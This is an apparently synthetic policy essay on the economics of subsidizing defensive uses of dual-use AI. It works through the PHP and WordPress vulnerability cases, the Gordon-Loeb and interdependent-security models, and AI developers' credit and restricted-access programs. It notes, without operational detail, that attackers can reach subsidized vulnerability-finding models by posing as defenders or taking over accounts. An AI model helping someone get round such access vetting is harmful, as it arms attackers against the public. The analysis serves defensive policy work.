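# The Economics of Subsidizing Defensive Uses of Dual-Use AI

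## What a defensive subsidy for dual-use AI is

A dual-use AI capability is one that helps both attackers and defenders. The clearest example is finding flaws in software, which is equally useful to a company that wants to repair its program and a criminal who wants to break into it. A defensive subsidy is any transfer that lowers the cost of protective work. It can be free use of a model, a discount, a grant, a reward for reporting a flaw, or the time of engineers whom somebody else pays.

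Governments, foundations and AI developers all pay such subsidies. In 2026, for example, both OpenAI and Anthropic gave selected defenders access to their strongest security models. Funders hope that as AI lowers the costs of both defense and attack, defenders will benefit more. That depends on what happens between the discovery of a flaw and its repair on the affected machines, and using an AI model is only one of the costs of that process.

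### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. An exploit can appear years after the vulnerability, as happened with a flaw in PHP, the programming language used by roughly 70 percent of websites. PHP is open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. The people responsible for an open-source project are called its maintainers, and they often work unpaid. PHP's security team includes both volunteers and developers paid by a nonprofit, the PHP Foundation.

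In 2024 the PHP Foundation obtained money from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, for PHP's first outside security audit in years. While repairing one of the flaws the auditors reported, a developer noticed signs of another, in which a request that ran out of memory at the wrong moment could corrupt PHP's internal data. According to the foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody could at first show a way to exploit the flaw. The security team drafted several fixes, but each threatened to break older programs, create a new way to crash servers, or force changes on many outside extensions. The team worked by consensus and could not agree on one, so the work stalled and restarted for months. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at Calif, a security firm that had begun auditing PHP twelve days earlier under an OpenAI program,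 reported that an attacker could use the flaw to take control of a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day.

An attacker with a comparable model can do what Calif did, and a second case shows how little it can cost. In July 2026 a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a commercially available OpenAI model, to examine the code of WordPress, which runs about a third of the web. The model found a way for an anonymous visitor to take over a standard site. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that this took ten hours and about $25 of computing, though the firm sells protection against this sort of attack. Exploit brokers, which buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, reportedly pay up to $500,000 for such a flaw, or 20,000 times the computing cost (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using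 OpenAI's GPT*). The $25 excludes any runs that found nothing, as well as the researcher's time and skill in choosing the target, steering the model and checking its output. Adding several thousand dollars for these would still leave the total far below the highest reported price.

Until WordPress's developers heard about the flaw, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix because the software's maker does not yet know of it. Whoever finds a zero-day can use it, sell it to a broker or report it. Some software makers and sponsors pay a bug bounty for reports so that they can fix the flaw. A model can help an honest finder write the report and demonstrate the damage, but it can also help an attacker rebuild an exploit from whatever leaks out while the maker is still working on the fix. PHP had such a leak when Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work. Greig (2026), in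 *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that copies kept circulating after the firm deleted the video and sped up other people's attempts to reproduce the attack. The foundation watched several of those attempts on the evening before the fix came out and found none that worked.

Each report then goes through triage, where the team checks whether the flaw is real, new and serious. This step takes defenders more work than attackers. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, counts 15 published vulnerabilities between July 1 and mid-October 2026, against 106 reports that the team closed as invalid, duplicate or not reproducible. That is about seven closed reports for every published vulnerability. AI has made reports much easier to write, but ruling out a bogus crash takes the team as long as confirming a real one. The team also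 uses AI for triage. Daybreak Red, the top tier of an OpenAI program restricted to approved defenders, helps it check claimed damage and group reports that share a cause. A person still tries to reproduce every problem and sets its severity. Attackers also have to sort good leads from bad, and the same model would help them, but they can discard anything doubtful and need only one lead that works.

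A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Models can help to draft and test patches, but they can also help an attacker compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Once a patch is released, users therefore need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. WordPress released its patch on July 17. Exploit code was public within hours, and reports of mass exploitation followed on July 19. PHP's fix became public some hours before its official release on October 21, when Chainguard, a company that had received it in advance, published it. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks even earlier, to October 17. Word of the flaw did not spread publicly until three days after that, so the attackers had either found it independently or learned of it through an earlier leak. PHP fixed seven more critical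 flaws in November, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) traces one of them to an incomplete repair in October.

A patch protects nobody until someone installs it. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) describes how WordPress could force automatic updates onto affected sites, though millions of sites remained exposed for a time. Many of those who run PHP had to install the patch themselves. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that they spent release day finding out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to confirm that it was installed. An analysis cited by Greig found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on old versions that the project no longer fixes. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never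 receive a patch. An AI model can help administrators find and update neglected machines, but it can also help attackers find the ones administrators missed.

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) concludes that, despite those numbers, defenders largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. But the case also shows that paying to find flaws may not speed up repairs when something else is holding them up. A public grant paid for the audit that produced the first clue in 2024, and the clue then went unaddressed for almost two years. The PHP Foundation blames both a lack of resources and the way the team made decisions. It was asking for sponsors in the same post, so it had an incentive to cite a lack of resources. Its criticism of the team's decision-making is more believable because it goes against the foundation's own interest.

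### The instruments

Between 2024 and 2026, PHP received several kinds of defensive subsidy. The Sovereign Tech Agency gave it a grant, and Calif supplied outside labor for an audit. PHP also received restricted access through Daybreak Red and, earlier, for a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which it reached through Alpha-Omega, an organization that funds open-source security. Usage credits and differential pricing instead lower the price defenders pay to use a model. A usage credit is a prepaid allowance for running a company's AI models, counted at list price. Differential pricing means charging defenders less than other users for the same capability. Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier than other users, or with fewer restrictions.

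| Instrument | Who pays | What becomes cheaper | Can an attacker benefit too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage credits | AI developer | Running models to find, check and fix flaws | Yes, by posing as a defender or taking over a defender's account |
| Discounts | AI developer, through lost revenue | The same work, for as long as the lower price lasts | Yes, in the same ways, and through resale |
| Early or restricted access | AI developer, through lost sales and the cost of vetting | Finding flaws before attackers have an equal tool | Not directly, until access leaks or an equal model becomes public |
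| Bug bounties | Software maker or sponsor | Getting outsiders to look for flaws and report them | Somewhat: a finder can use the bounty as a floor when bargaining with other buyers |
| Grants | Governments, foundations, companies | Maintainers' time, audits, triage staff | Little, except by studying the patches that result |
| Donated labor | The workers' employer or a program's sponsor | Expert audits and repairs | Only if findings leak before the patch |

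An attacker can benefit from a subsidy by gaining access to what it pays for, such as a defender's account, or by exploiting what the subsidized work produces, such as a leaked report or a published fix. Vetting recipients guards only against the first route. Vetting also becomes ineffective once someone releases an open-weight model of similar ability, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control.

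The WordPress case also shows a limit of price cuts. When a single successful search costs $25, a 50% discount saves $12.50, which is too little to change what an attacker or defender does. Credits matter more to a project that wants to scan its whole code base repeatedly, but even then the model may cost less than paying people to read the results.

### Where the idea comes from

The argument for favoring protective technology predates current AI models. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) reasoned that bans on commercially attractive technologies would probably fail, but that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others, so that vaccines, for example, arrive before biological weapons. He called this policy differential technological development.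 The passage is awkward for dual-use capabilities because it says that developments that advance offense and defense equally "are neutral from a security perspective". Bostrom made an exception for advances by countries "we identify as responsible", which gain an edge over potential enemies.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a tool for research funders and regulators. They modeled it on climate policy, where support for low-emission technologies changes the relative timing of clean and dirty ones. They proposed delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing those that reduce it, namely defensive technologies, safety technologies and substitutes for the risky ones. The approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and shift its timing, and they found that both are sometimes possible.

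Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought the idea to a wider public in late November 2023 with the essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) presented the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin called the program d/acc, or defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential.

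All three proposals choose between technologies. That approach does not work for a model that finds software flaws, because the same program can be used to protect or to attack. In 2025, *Asymmetry by Design*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed choosing between users instead. It sets out three levels of differential access, each meant to favor defenders. Developers would promote lower-risk capabilities openly, control the distribution of medium-risk ones while giving some defenders priority, and restrict the riskiest to selected defenders. This is close to Bostrom's exception, with trusted users in place of trusted countries, and it has the same problem that somebody has to decide who is trustworthy. It also fits poorly with the "decentralized" in Buterin's formula, because at the strictest level a handful of companies control who gets access.

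### When a subsidy tilts the balance

A subsidy favors defense only if it lowers the expected harm from attacks (the damage they would do, weighted by their likelihood) after attackers have adapted to it. The right baseline is the expected harm without the subsidy. Comparing with last year can mislead because attackers' tools improve whether or not anyone subsidizes defense.

How attackers adapt can determine whether a subsidy helps or does harm. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities. Defenders find and remove each one with probability *d*, and attackers independently find each one with probability *a*. On average, the attackers then have 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) usable vulnerabilities. If both probabilities are 10 percent, they have 9. A subsidy that doubles the defenders' rate to 20 percent reduces this to 8. If the attackers respond to the subsidy by raising their own rate to 15 percent,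 they have 12, and the subsidy has done harm. But if they would have reached 15 percent anyway, they would have had 13.5 without the subsidy, so it has helped even though the number rose from 9 to 12.

If AI improves both sides at once, the same formula leaves attackers with 25 flaws when both rates are 50 percent, and with 9 again when both are 90 percent. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in 2019, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarizes the reasoning. More investment by both sides favors the attacker at first, because the attacker needs only a flaw that the defender missed. At higher levels of investment, it favors the defender, because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and the defender can eventually find them all. On this view, a subsidy might help defenders get through the stage that favors attackers more quickly.

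Slow installation can prevent that improvement. If half of all machines never receive patches, as Cisco Talos feared for PHP, the average machine is open to 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*/2) flaws. With both rates at 10, 50 and 90 percent, the results are 9.5, 37.5 and 49.5, so the number keeps rising as the rates rise. Murphy and Stone similarly point out that many real firms do not invest in defense when attackers invest. By the UK government's count, only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

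The calculation is crude because it ignores that some flaws matter far more than others and that new code and repairs can introduce new ones. It also assumes that attackers and defenders search independently, which is probably too pessimistic. Calif and OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day, which suggests that searchers with similar tools tend to find similar flaws. The more the searches overlap, the more defenders can reduce what attackers find by fixing flaws first.

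A tilt is durable only if the gain outlasts the payments or the payments can continue. A single subsidy can produce some gains that outlast the payments and others that don't. Once PHP's developers have properly removed a flaw and a site has installed the fix, the site stays protected against that flaw after the audit money runs out. Triage needs continued funding because reports keep arriving, and the queue grows again if the foundation's sponsors stop paying.

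## Why markets underprovide security

Companies and individuals buy a lot of protection without a subsidy because a break-in would cost them money. A subsidy makes economic sense only where they skip protection worth more to society than it costs. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) attributes such gaps to externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker. A firm that ignores externalities can act rationally and still spend too little on security. Underspending has other causes too, and a subsidy is not always the best remedy.

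### Losses that fall on someone else

Cash machine fraud is an early example. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compares countries with different rules for disputed withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and fraud eventually became widespread. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively. A subsidy would probably have done little for the European banks, which already spent more but lacked a reason to spend it well.

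The same problem arises when attackers use one person's computer against somebody else. Anderson, borrowing a point from the economist Hal Varian, observed that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for antivirus software but would hardly pay $1 to keep the machine from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Similarly, Murphy and Stone note that a company is rarely liable for what consumers lose when their data leak, so it can rationally ignore those losses.

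An externality justifies any measure that makes the decision-maker account for other people's losses. Varian proposed charging the networks from which attack traffic comes. According to *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution and proposed trading vulnerability credits the way firms trade carbon credits. A subsidy can have the same effect by paying for protection instead of charging for its absence. In each case, someone has to work out how large the payment should be.

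### How much a firm spends and how much it should

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, derived the amount that a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection, and let *L* be the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. Spending *z* dollars lowers the probability of success from *v* to *S*(*z*). The firm's net gain is then

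(*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*.

Each additional dollar reduces the firm's expected loss by less than the one before, so the firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces that loss by exactly one dollar. This happens when −*S*′(*z*) × *L* = 1, where *S*′ is the slope of *S*.

To get a formula for spending, Gordon and Loeb assumed that *S*(*z*) = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is and β is at least 1. With *y* = α*z* + 1, the rule gives *y*^(β+1) = αβ*vL*, and the firm's best spending is (*y* − 1)/α. If αβ*vL* is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing.

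Dividing the best spending by *vL*, the loss the firm would expect if it added no protection, gives β(*y* − 1)/*y*^(β+1). This share is largest when *y* = (β + 1)/β, where it equals (β/(β + 1))^(β+1). The maximum is 25 percent when β is 1 and rises toward 1/*e*, about 37 percent, as β grows. Gordon and Loeb found the same ceiling for a second formula, *S*(*z*) = *v*^(α*z*+1), under which highly vulnerable systems are very expensive to protect. With α at 0.00001 and *L* at $400,000, the firm spends money only if *v* is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. It rationally adds no protection to its most vulnerable systems, even if break-ins there would hurt other people.

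Gordon and Loeb proved the ceiling only for these two families of formulas. They assumed that new protection has no fixed cost, and they excluded catastrophic losses and attackers' reactions. They also counted only the firm's own losses, and this limitation matters most for subsidies.

Suppose that an attack is certain and that a firm spending *z* dollars on security has a 0.5/(α*z* + 1) probability of a breach, with α = 0.00001 per dollar. A breach costs the firm $1 million and other people $4 million. The firm minimizes its own spending plus expected losses when (α*z* + 1)² = 0.5 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 5, so it spends about $124,000, which leaves a 22 percent chance of a breach. Counting everyone's losses raises the right-hand side to 25 and the best spending to $400,000, which reduces the chance of a breach to 10 percent. The additional $276,000 prevents $618,000 in expected losses, a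 net gain of about $342,000. A manager who followed the 37 percent rule, which caps spending at that share of the firm's expected loss, would reject the $400,000 budget because it is 80 percent of the $500,000 that the firm itself expects to lose without protection.

A subsidy of 80 percent closes the gap. The firm pays 20 cents of each dollar spent on protection, so it stops spending when the last dollar saves it 20 cents. Since the firm bears a fifth of all losses, that dollar saves society one dollar in total. In this model, the right subsidy rate is the share of the loss that falls on others.

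The funder pays $320,000 in this example, and about $99,000 of that replaces money the firm would have spent anyway. Subsidizing only the spending above $124,000 would achieve the same result for $221,000, but the funder would have to know how much the firm had planned to spend, which the firm has an incentive to understate. A fixed credit of $100,000 might achieve nothing, because the firm could apply it to work already in its budget, keep $100,000 of its own money and still stop at $124,000. A percentage discount avoids this problem because it makes additional protection cheaper for the firm.

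Subsidizing the wrong spending can do harm. Suppose the 80 percent subsidy applies only to approved products that are a quarter as effective per dollar as what the firm would otherwise buy. The firm still switches, because it now pays 80 cents for protection that used to cost it a dollar. It buys $600,000 worth of approved products and has a 20 percent chance of a breach. Spending and expected losses total $1.6 million, compared with $1.24 million without any subsidy.

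American electricity regulation has a milder version of this problem. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission lets utilities charge customers more if they make cybersecurity investments from a preapproved list. Sridhar and Cilluffo argue in *How the Economics of Cybersecurity Favor Attackers* that the list omits many promising new technologies and so discourages utilities from adopting them. They would pay for results instead, such as how quickly an operator can rebuild a critical system from scratch. Results are harder to verify than purchases, but the example suggests that a funder should be willing to spend considerable money on checking to avoid paying for ineffective work.

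The formula also helps explain why some firms spend nothing. If the chance of an attack is 15 percent, the expected loss for the firm in the example is too small to justify any spending, even though the best amount for society would still be about $94,000. Murphy and Stone think many poorly defended companies have bet that attackers will not bother with them. AI makes this bet worse by lowering the cost of each attack. Such companies tend to raise their spending sharply only after a successful attack, so a subsidy could help just by getting them to act earlier.

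### Free riding on shared defenses

Some protection is a public good, meaning that everyone can use it at once and nobody can easily exclude others. A repair to PHP is one example, because every site can install it. Each user would like somebody else to do the work. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, showed that the result depends on how individual efforts combine, and used city walls to illustrate three cases:

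- **Total effort:** the strength of the wall depends on the sum of everyone's work.
- **Weakest link:** the wall is only as good as its lowest point.
- **Best shot:** the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

Searching a shared program for flaws is close to a total-effort problem, in which security depends on the sum of everyone's work. In Varian's model, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all of that work. If all users are alike, the total amount of work is the same whether the program has ten users or ten million, although the amount worth doing grows with the number of users. A bank that depends heavily on a program may also end up searching it at great expense, even though a specialist with little to gain could do it for less. This justifies a grant or contract for the specialist.

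However, donated work can displace existing work. When security depends on total effort, a contributor who wants a certain amount of searching done will do one hour less for every hour an outsider donates. The donation adds nothing until it exceeds what the contributor would have done alone. A discount for the contributor avoids this problem because it raises the amount of searching the contributor wants. The problem is smaller for neglected open-source projects, which have little existing work to displace.

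In Varian's model, the best-shot and total-effort cases have the same outcome, in which one party makes all the effort. For a funder, the best-shot case favors one excellent audit over many mediocre ones.

An office network is often a weakest-link case, because an attacker who gets into the least protected machine can reach the rest. Nobody gains by doing more than the least careful member, so the member with the lowest benefit relative to cost determines everyone's security. If all members are alike, the best outcome they can reach on their own is also the best for society, so there is nothing for a subsidy to correct. If their costs differ, the member with the highest cost limits everyone's security. The funder should subsidize that member rather than offer a general discount, because most of the money from a general discount would go to members whose extra effort would make no difference.

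### Waiting for others to protect themselves

Firms can remain unprotected even when they would all gain from protection and could afford it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies this problem using airlines, which can screen the bags they check in but usually have no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. In the paper's numerical example, each of two firms has a 20 percent chance of a $1,000 loss that starts on its own premises. Each also has a 10 percent chance of a loss that comes from the other firm if that firm is unprotected. Protection costs $185 and stops only the losses that start on a firm's own premises.

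If the other firm has protection, a firm buys it too, because protection costs $185 and saves an expected $200. If the other firm has none, the firm does not buy, because it expects to lose $285 in total with protection and $280 without. In this model, a second loss adds no further damage. Both firms may therefore end up protected at a cost of $185 each, or unprotected at an expected cost of $280 each, where neither can do better by buying protection alone.

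Here a small, temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect. Paying one firm slightly more than $5 makes protection worthwhile for it whatever the other firm does. The other firm then buys protection without a subsidy, and together the two are $190 better off. When the payment stops, neither has a reason to drop protection. In larger groups, a funder may have to persuade several members before the rest follow. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) showed that the smallest group that can get everyone else to follow is also the cheapest to persuade.

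The effect depends on the price of protection. At $250, both firms would still be better off if both had it, but each would then be $50 better off dropping its own protection. The funder would have to pay each firm more than $50 for as long as it wanted them to stay protected.

Computer networks are harder to tip than airlines because one infected computer can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With ten computers and the same probabilities, an owner would pay only about $77 for protection if the other nine were unprotected. Protection costs $185, so persuading that owner to buy it takes a subsidy of about $108. As the network grows, the amount an owner would pay falls toward zero. A rule requiring everyone to buy protection avoids the need for this subsidy, as does an industry association that makes protection a condition of doing business with its members.

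### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Software makers might still compete on security if customers could recognize it. Anderson used the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market to explain why they often don't. Half the cars are good and worth $3,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which are which, so buyers will offer at most the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which leaves only the bad cars, and the price falls to $1,000.

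Software buyers cannot easily tell how secure a product is, so a secure product earns little or no premium over an insecure one. *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* quotes Anderson and Moore's view that the software market is even worse than the used-car market, because software makers do not know how secure their own products are. Anderson also pointed out that in markets where people want the product that everyone else uses, an early lead is so valuable that it is perfectly rational to release a flawed version and fix it later.

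The direct remedy is to give buyers information about security. Sridhar and Cilluffo recommend an independent body to certify products, building on a US labeling program for internet-connected devices that works much like energy efficiency labels. Customers learn nothing when a subsidy pays for a company's private search for flaws, so a public grant for an audit does more if the auditors publish their results. Makers may also have less excuse for not knowing about flaws in their products, because AI models can search code cheaply. But the number of flaws a model finds is a poor measure of a product's quality, since it also depends on how hard someone looked.

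### When protection moves the attack elsewhere

One person's protection can also harm others by making them the next target, a possibility the case for subsidies has so far left out. A thief who sees a car alarm may take the car beside it instead. The alarm then helps its owner but harms the neighbor, and a subsidy for alarms would pay for shifting thefts to other cars.

In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a radio tracker hidden in cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so the tracker doesn't make a particular car less likely to be stolen, but it makes stealing any car in the area riskier. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston and 35 percent in Newark after the tracker arrived. Other causes may have contributed to those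 declines, but Ayres and Levitt also found a sharp drop in central cities in their statistical analysis. The benefit to other people was around ten times the benefit to the buyer, which is a strong argument for a subsidy.

In Mexico, Ford installed the same tracker in particular new models and advertised which ones had it. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) found that thefts of those models fell by about 55 percent in the states with the program. But thefts of cars without trackers rose in neighboring states, especially thefts of the same Ford models, which had no trackers there. This increase offset most of the reduction. Whether the tracker helped or hurt other owners depended on whether thieves could tell which cars had it.

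Much computer protection resembles the Mexican program. Attackers can often scan the internet for servers running old software, so a subsidy that helps one hospital update may send them to another. If every breach the hospital avoids hits an equally valuable victim instead, the subsidy has no social benefit. Fixing a flaw in the shared software is less likely to divert attacks if the update reaches nearly everyone. Concealed monitoring can also deter attackers from a whole group of potential victims, as long as the funder does not publish who has it.

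### Liability, mandates and insurance

One objection to subsidizing software security is that it rewards companies that make insecure products. Sridhar and Cilluffo point out that Microsoft's service agreements make customers accept its software with all its faults, including vulnerabilities. If the public also pays to find and repair those faults, a careless company avoids paying for both the harm to its customers and the repairs. Other companies may then put off security work because they expect a funder to pay for it later.

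Liability would make the company pay instead. In the earlier example, a firm that had to compensate others for their $4 million loss would face the full $5 million loss and would spend $400,000 on security without a subsidy. Its expected costs, including compensation, would be $900,000, compared with $347,000 under neither policy and $180,000 under the 80 percent subsidy. Both policies produce the same security at this firm, but the subsidy makes a business that endangers others more profitable and so may attract more such businesses. Liability gives such a business a reason to shrink or change its product.

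Liability rules are limited because some of the people who could improve security cannot pay damages. An unpaid maintainer earns nothing from the code and can respond to a liability rule by no longer publishing it. A small water utility may have some money, but too little for the threat of a larger judgment to change what it spends. If its assets are worth $1 million, a $5 million judgment can take no more from it than its own $1 million loss would, so it will still spend only $124,000. *Operation Patchlight*, Miles Brundage's 2025 proposal for $2.4 billion in funding over three years, describes infrastructure defenders who are often a single administrator or a small team. American hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment. Fining such an organization could take away the money it needs to improve.

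Liability is also difficult to apply. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag held the bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, and where the bag had come from. A court would have similar trouble tracing a breach through several companies' software. Varian found that when security depends on everyone's total effort, a charge works well if it falls on whoever can prevent the failure at the lowest cost. For weakest-link systems, where security depends on whoever makes the least effort, he recommended a negligence rule, under which anyone who meets a standard of care owes nothing.

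*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models a market in which clients cannot observe how much firms spend on security. The firms spend too little, and either requiring a minimum level of spending or shifting losses from clients to firms corrects this as far as the lack of information allows. In practice, a regulator may choose the wrong minimum. *Scarcity of User Information and the Link Between Computer Security and Reliability* adds that users often cannot distinguish a security failure from an ordinary malfunction. When the same programming errors cause both, and the weakest component determines security, a standard that covers only security or only reliability is inefficient.

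Sridhar and Cilluffo worry that mandates turn security into a compliance exercise while attackers keep changing their methods. They would start with government purchasing. A contract could require a vendor to fix serious vulnerabilities by a deadline or pay a penalty, and other customers would benefit from the same fixes. For large vendors, this seems better than a subsidy because they already have the money and engineers to make the fixes. But purchasing gives the government no leverage over volunteers who don't sell their software.

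Insurance is a limited remedy for underinvestment in security. An insurer can offer lower premiums to customers who protect themselves, if it can verify their precautions. But a policy normally covers only the customer's own losses, so even a perfectly priced one would lead the firm in the example to spend $124,000. Kunreuther and Heal observe that a single insurer covering everyone would have an incentive to prevent the losses that customers cause each other. Competing insurers lack that incentive. If insurers cannot observe their customers' precautions, insurance can even make those customers more careless.

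The choice between liability and subsidy is hardest where commercial products contain volunteers' code. Brundage cites an estimate that 70 percent of the code in commercial use comes from open-source libraries. Making the seller of the finished product liable would spare the volunteers and give the seller a reason to pay for repairs. But thousands of sellers may use the same library, and each would still prefer that another seller pay. Liability could therefore bring in private money without ending the free riding, so the sellers would need a way to share the cost.

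## Credits, discounts and restricted access

AI developers have begun to subsidize other people's security. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced more than $1.1 billion in defensive subsidies, nearly all of it for use of their own models. Some of these offers lower the price of a model, while others let defenders use a model in ways the public cannot.

### Anthropic's offers

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public because of its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits across the whole group and $4 million in cash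 to open-source security organizations. Once the credits ended, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.

The $100 million in credits is a maximum, and Anthropic did not publish how it would divide the money. With about 50 participants, the average is at most $2 million each. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. If they drew on the same credits, the maximum average fell to $500,000. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than a small town's water utility serves.

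Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Confidentiality agreements at first limited what partners could tell outsiders, but Tech Brew reported in late May that Anthropic had begun letting them share findings with other companies' security teams and the public.

In August, Anthropic added a $35 million credit fund for organizations that help secure open-source software. In October it replaced the invitation-only approach with three tiers that organizations can apply for, and it is moving Glasswing's members into the most restricted one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets these terms:

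| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized simulated attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

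All three tiers cover Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. None allows extortion, mass destruction of data or physical damage. Approval covers only an organization's own security work unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and by default it keeps users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

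Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same price for the version anyone can buy, which is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. Approved defenders therefore get no discount, but their version blocks less of their work.

### OpenAI's offers

OpenAI's Daybreak program has two levels. Daybreak Blue provides mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized models for more sensitive tasks, such as testing whether an exploit works. About 2,000 organizations and workspaces had access by September 3, 2026, when OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment to defenders with few resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water systems, electric grid operators, state and local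 governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The offer starts in the United States, and OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months of the announcement.

It is less clear what the $1 billion consists of. OpenAI's announcement describes it both as subsidized access alone and as a package of access, training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI's *Daybreak* calls it $1 billion in credits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it as credit against OpenAI's own products, so a recipient cannot spend it on a competitor's model or on hiring another engineer. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that an expression of interest guarantees neither eligibility nor funding.

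A week later, OpenAI made a separate agreement with the US General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) extends the same terms to state, local and tribal governments. They pay half the commercial price for usage and nothing for the license, which normally costs $15 per user per month. Every verified government body can use Daybreak Blue at half price, but must request Daybreak Red and pay the standard price for it. The agreement runs for 27 months, from October 2026 through December 2028, so a public utility has much longer to plan than it does with the six-month credits, although it has to pay half of each bill.

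Neither company has published how much credit its recipients have used. On November 1, about two months into the six-month period, OpenAI was still advertising the full $1 billion.

### Why a seller might charge defenders less

Charging different buyers different prices for the same thing, known as price discrimination, can be profitable. Suppose ten banks would each pay up to $100,000 a year for an AI scanning service, and ten water utilities would each pay up to $20,000. Serving each customer costs the developer $5,000 a year. If the developer has to set one price, its best choice is $100,000, which only the banks will pay, and it earns $950,000. A price of $20,000 would bring in the utilities but reduce its profit to $300,000. With a separate price for each group, it serves all twenty customers and earns $1.1 million.

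In this example, the utilities get a service they would otherwise go without, the banks pay no more than before, and the developer makes an additional $150,000. But the developer has to be able to tell the two groups apart, verify which group each buyer belongs to, and prevent buyers from passing on the service. Otherwise, banks will find a way to pay the utilities' price.

For most products, such a failure costs the seller some revenue, but with a dual-use AI capability, the person who slips through may be an attacker, whose victims bear most of the damage. This is another externality, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on vetting, although fear of bad publicity or regulation may push it to spend more.

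**False applicants.** Anthropic asks individual applicants for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organizations must provide a legal name, address and registration number. These checks establish who is applying but reveal little about what the applicant will do. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation also needs a business registration at least one year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. A criminal group could still meet these requirements, but doing so would take time and risk exposing real people. The checks on applicants' security are weaker, because organizations attest to many of the required controls themselves.

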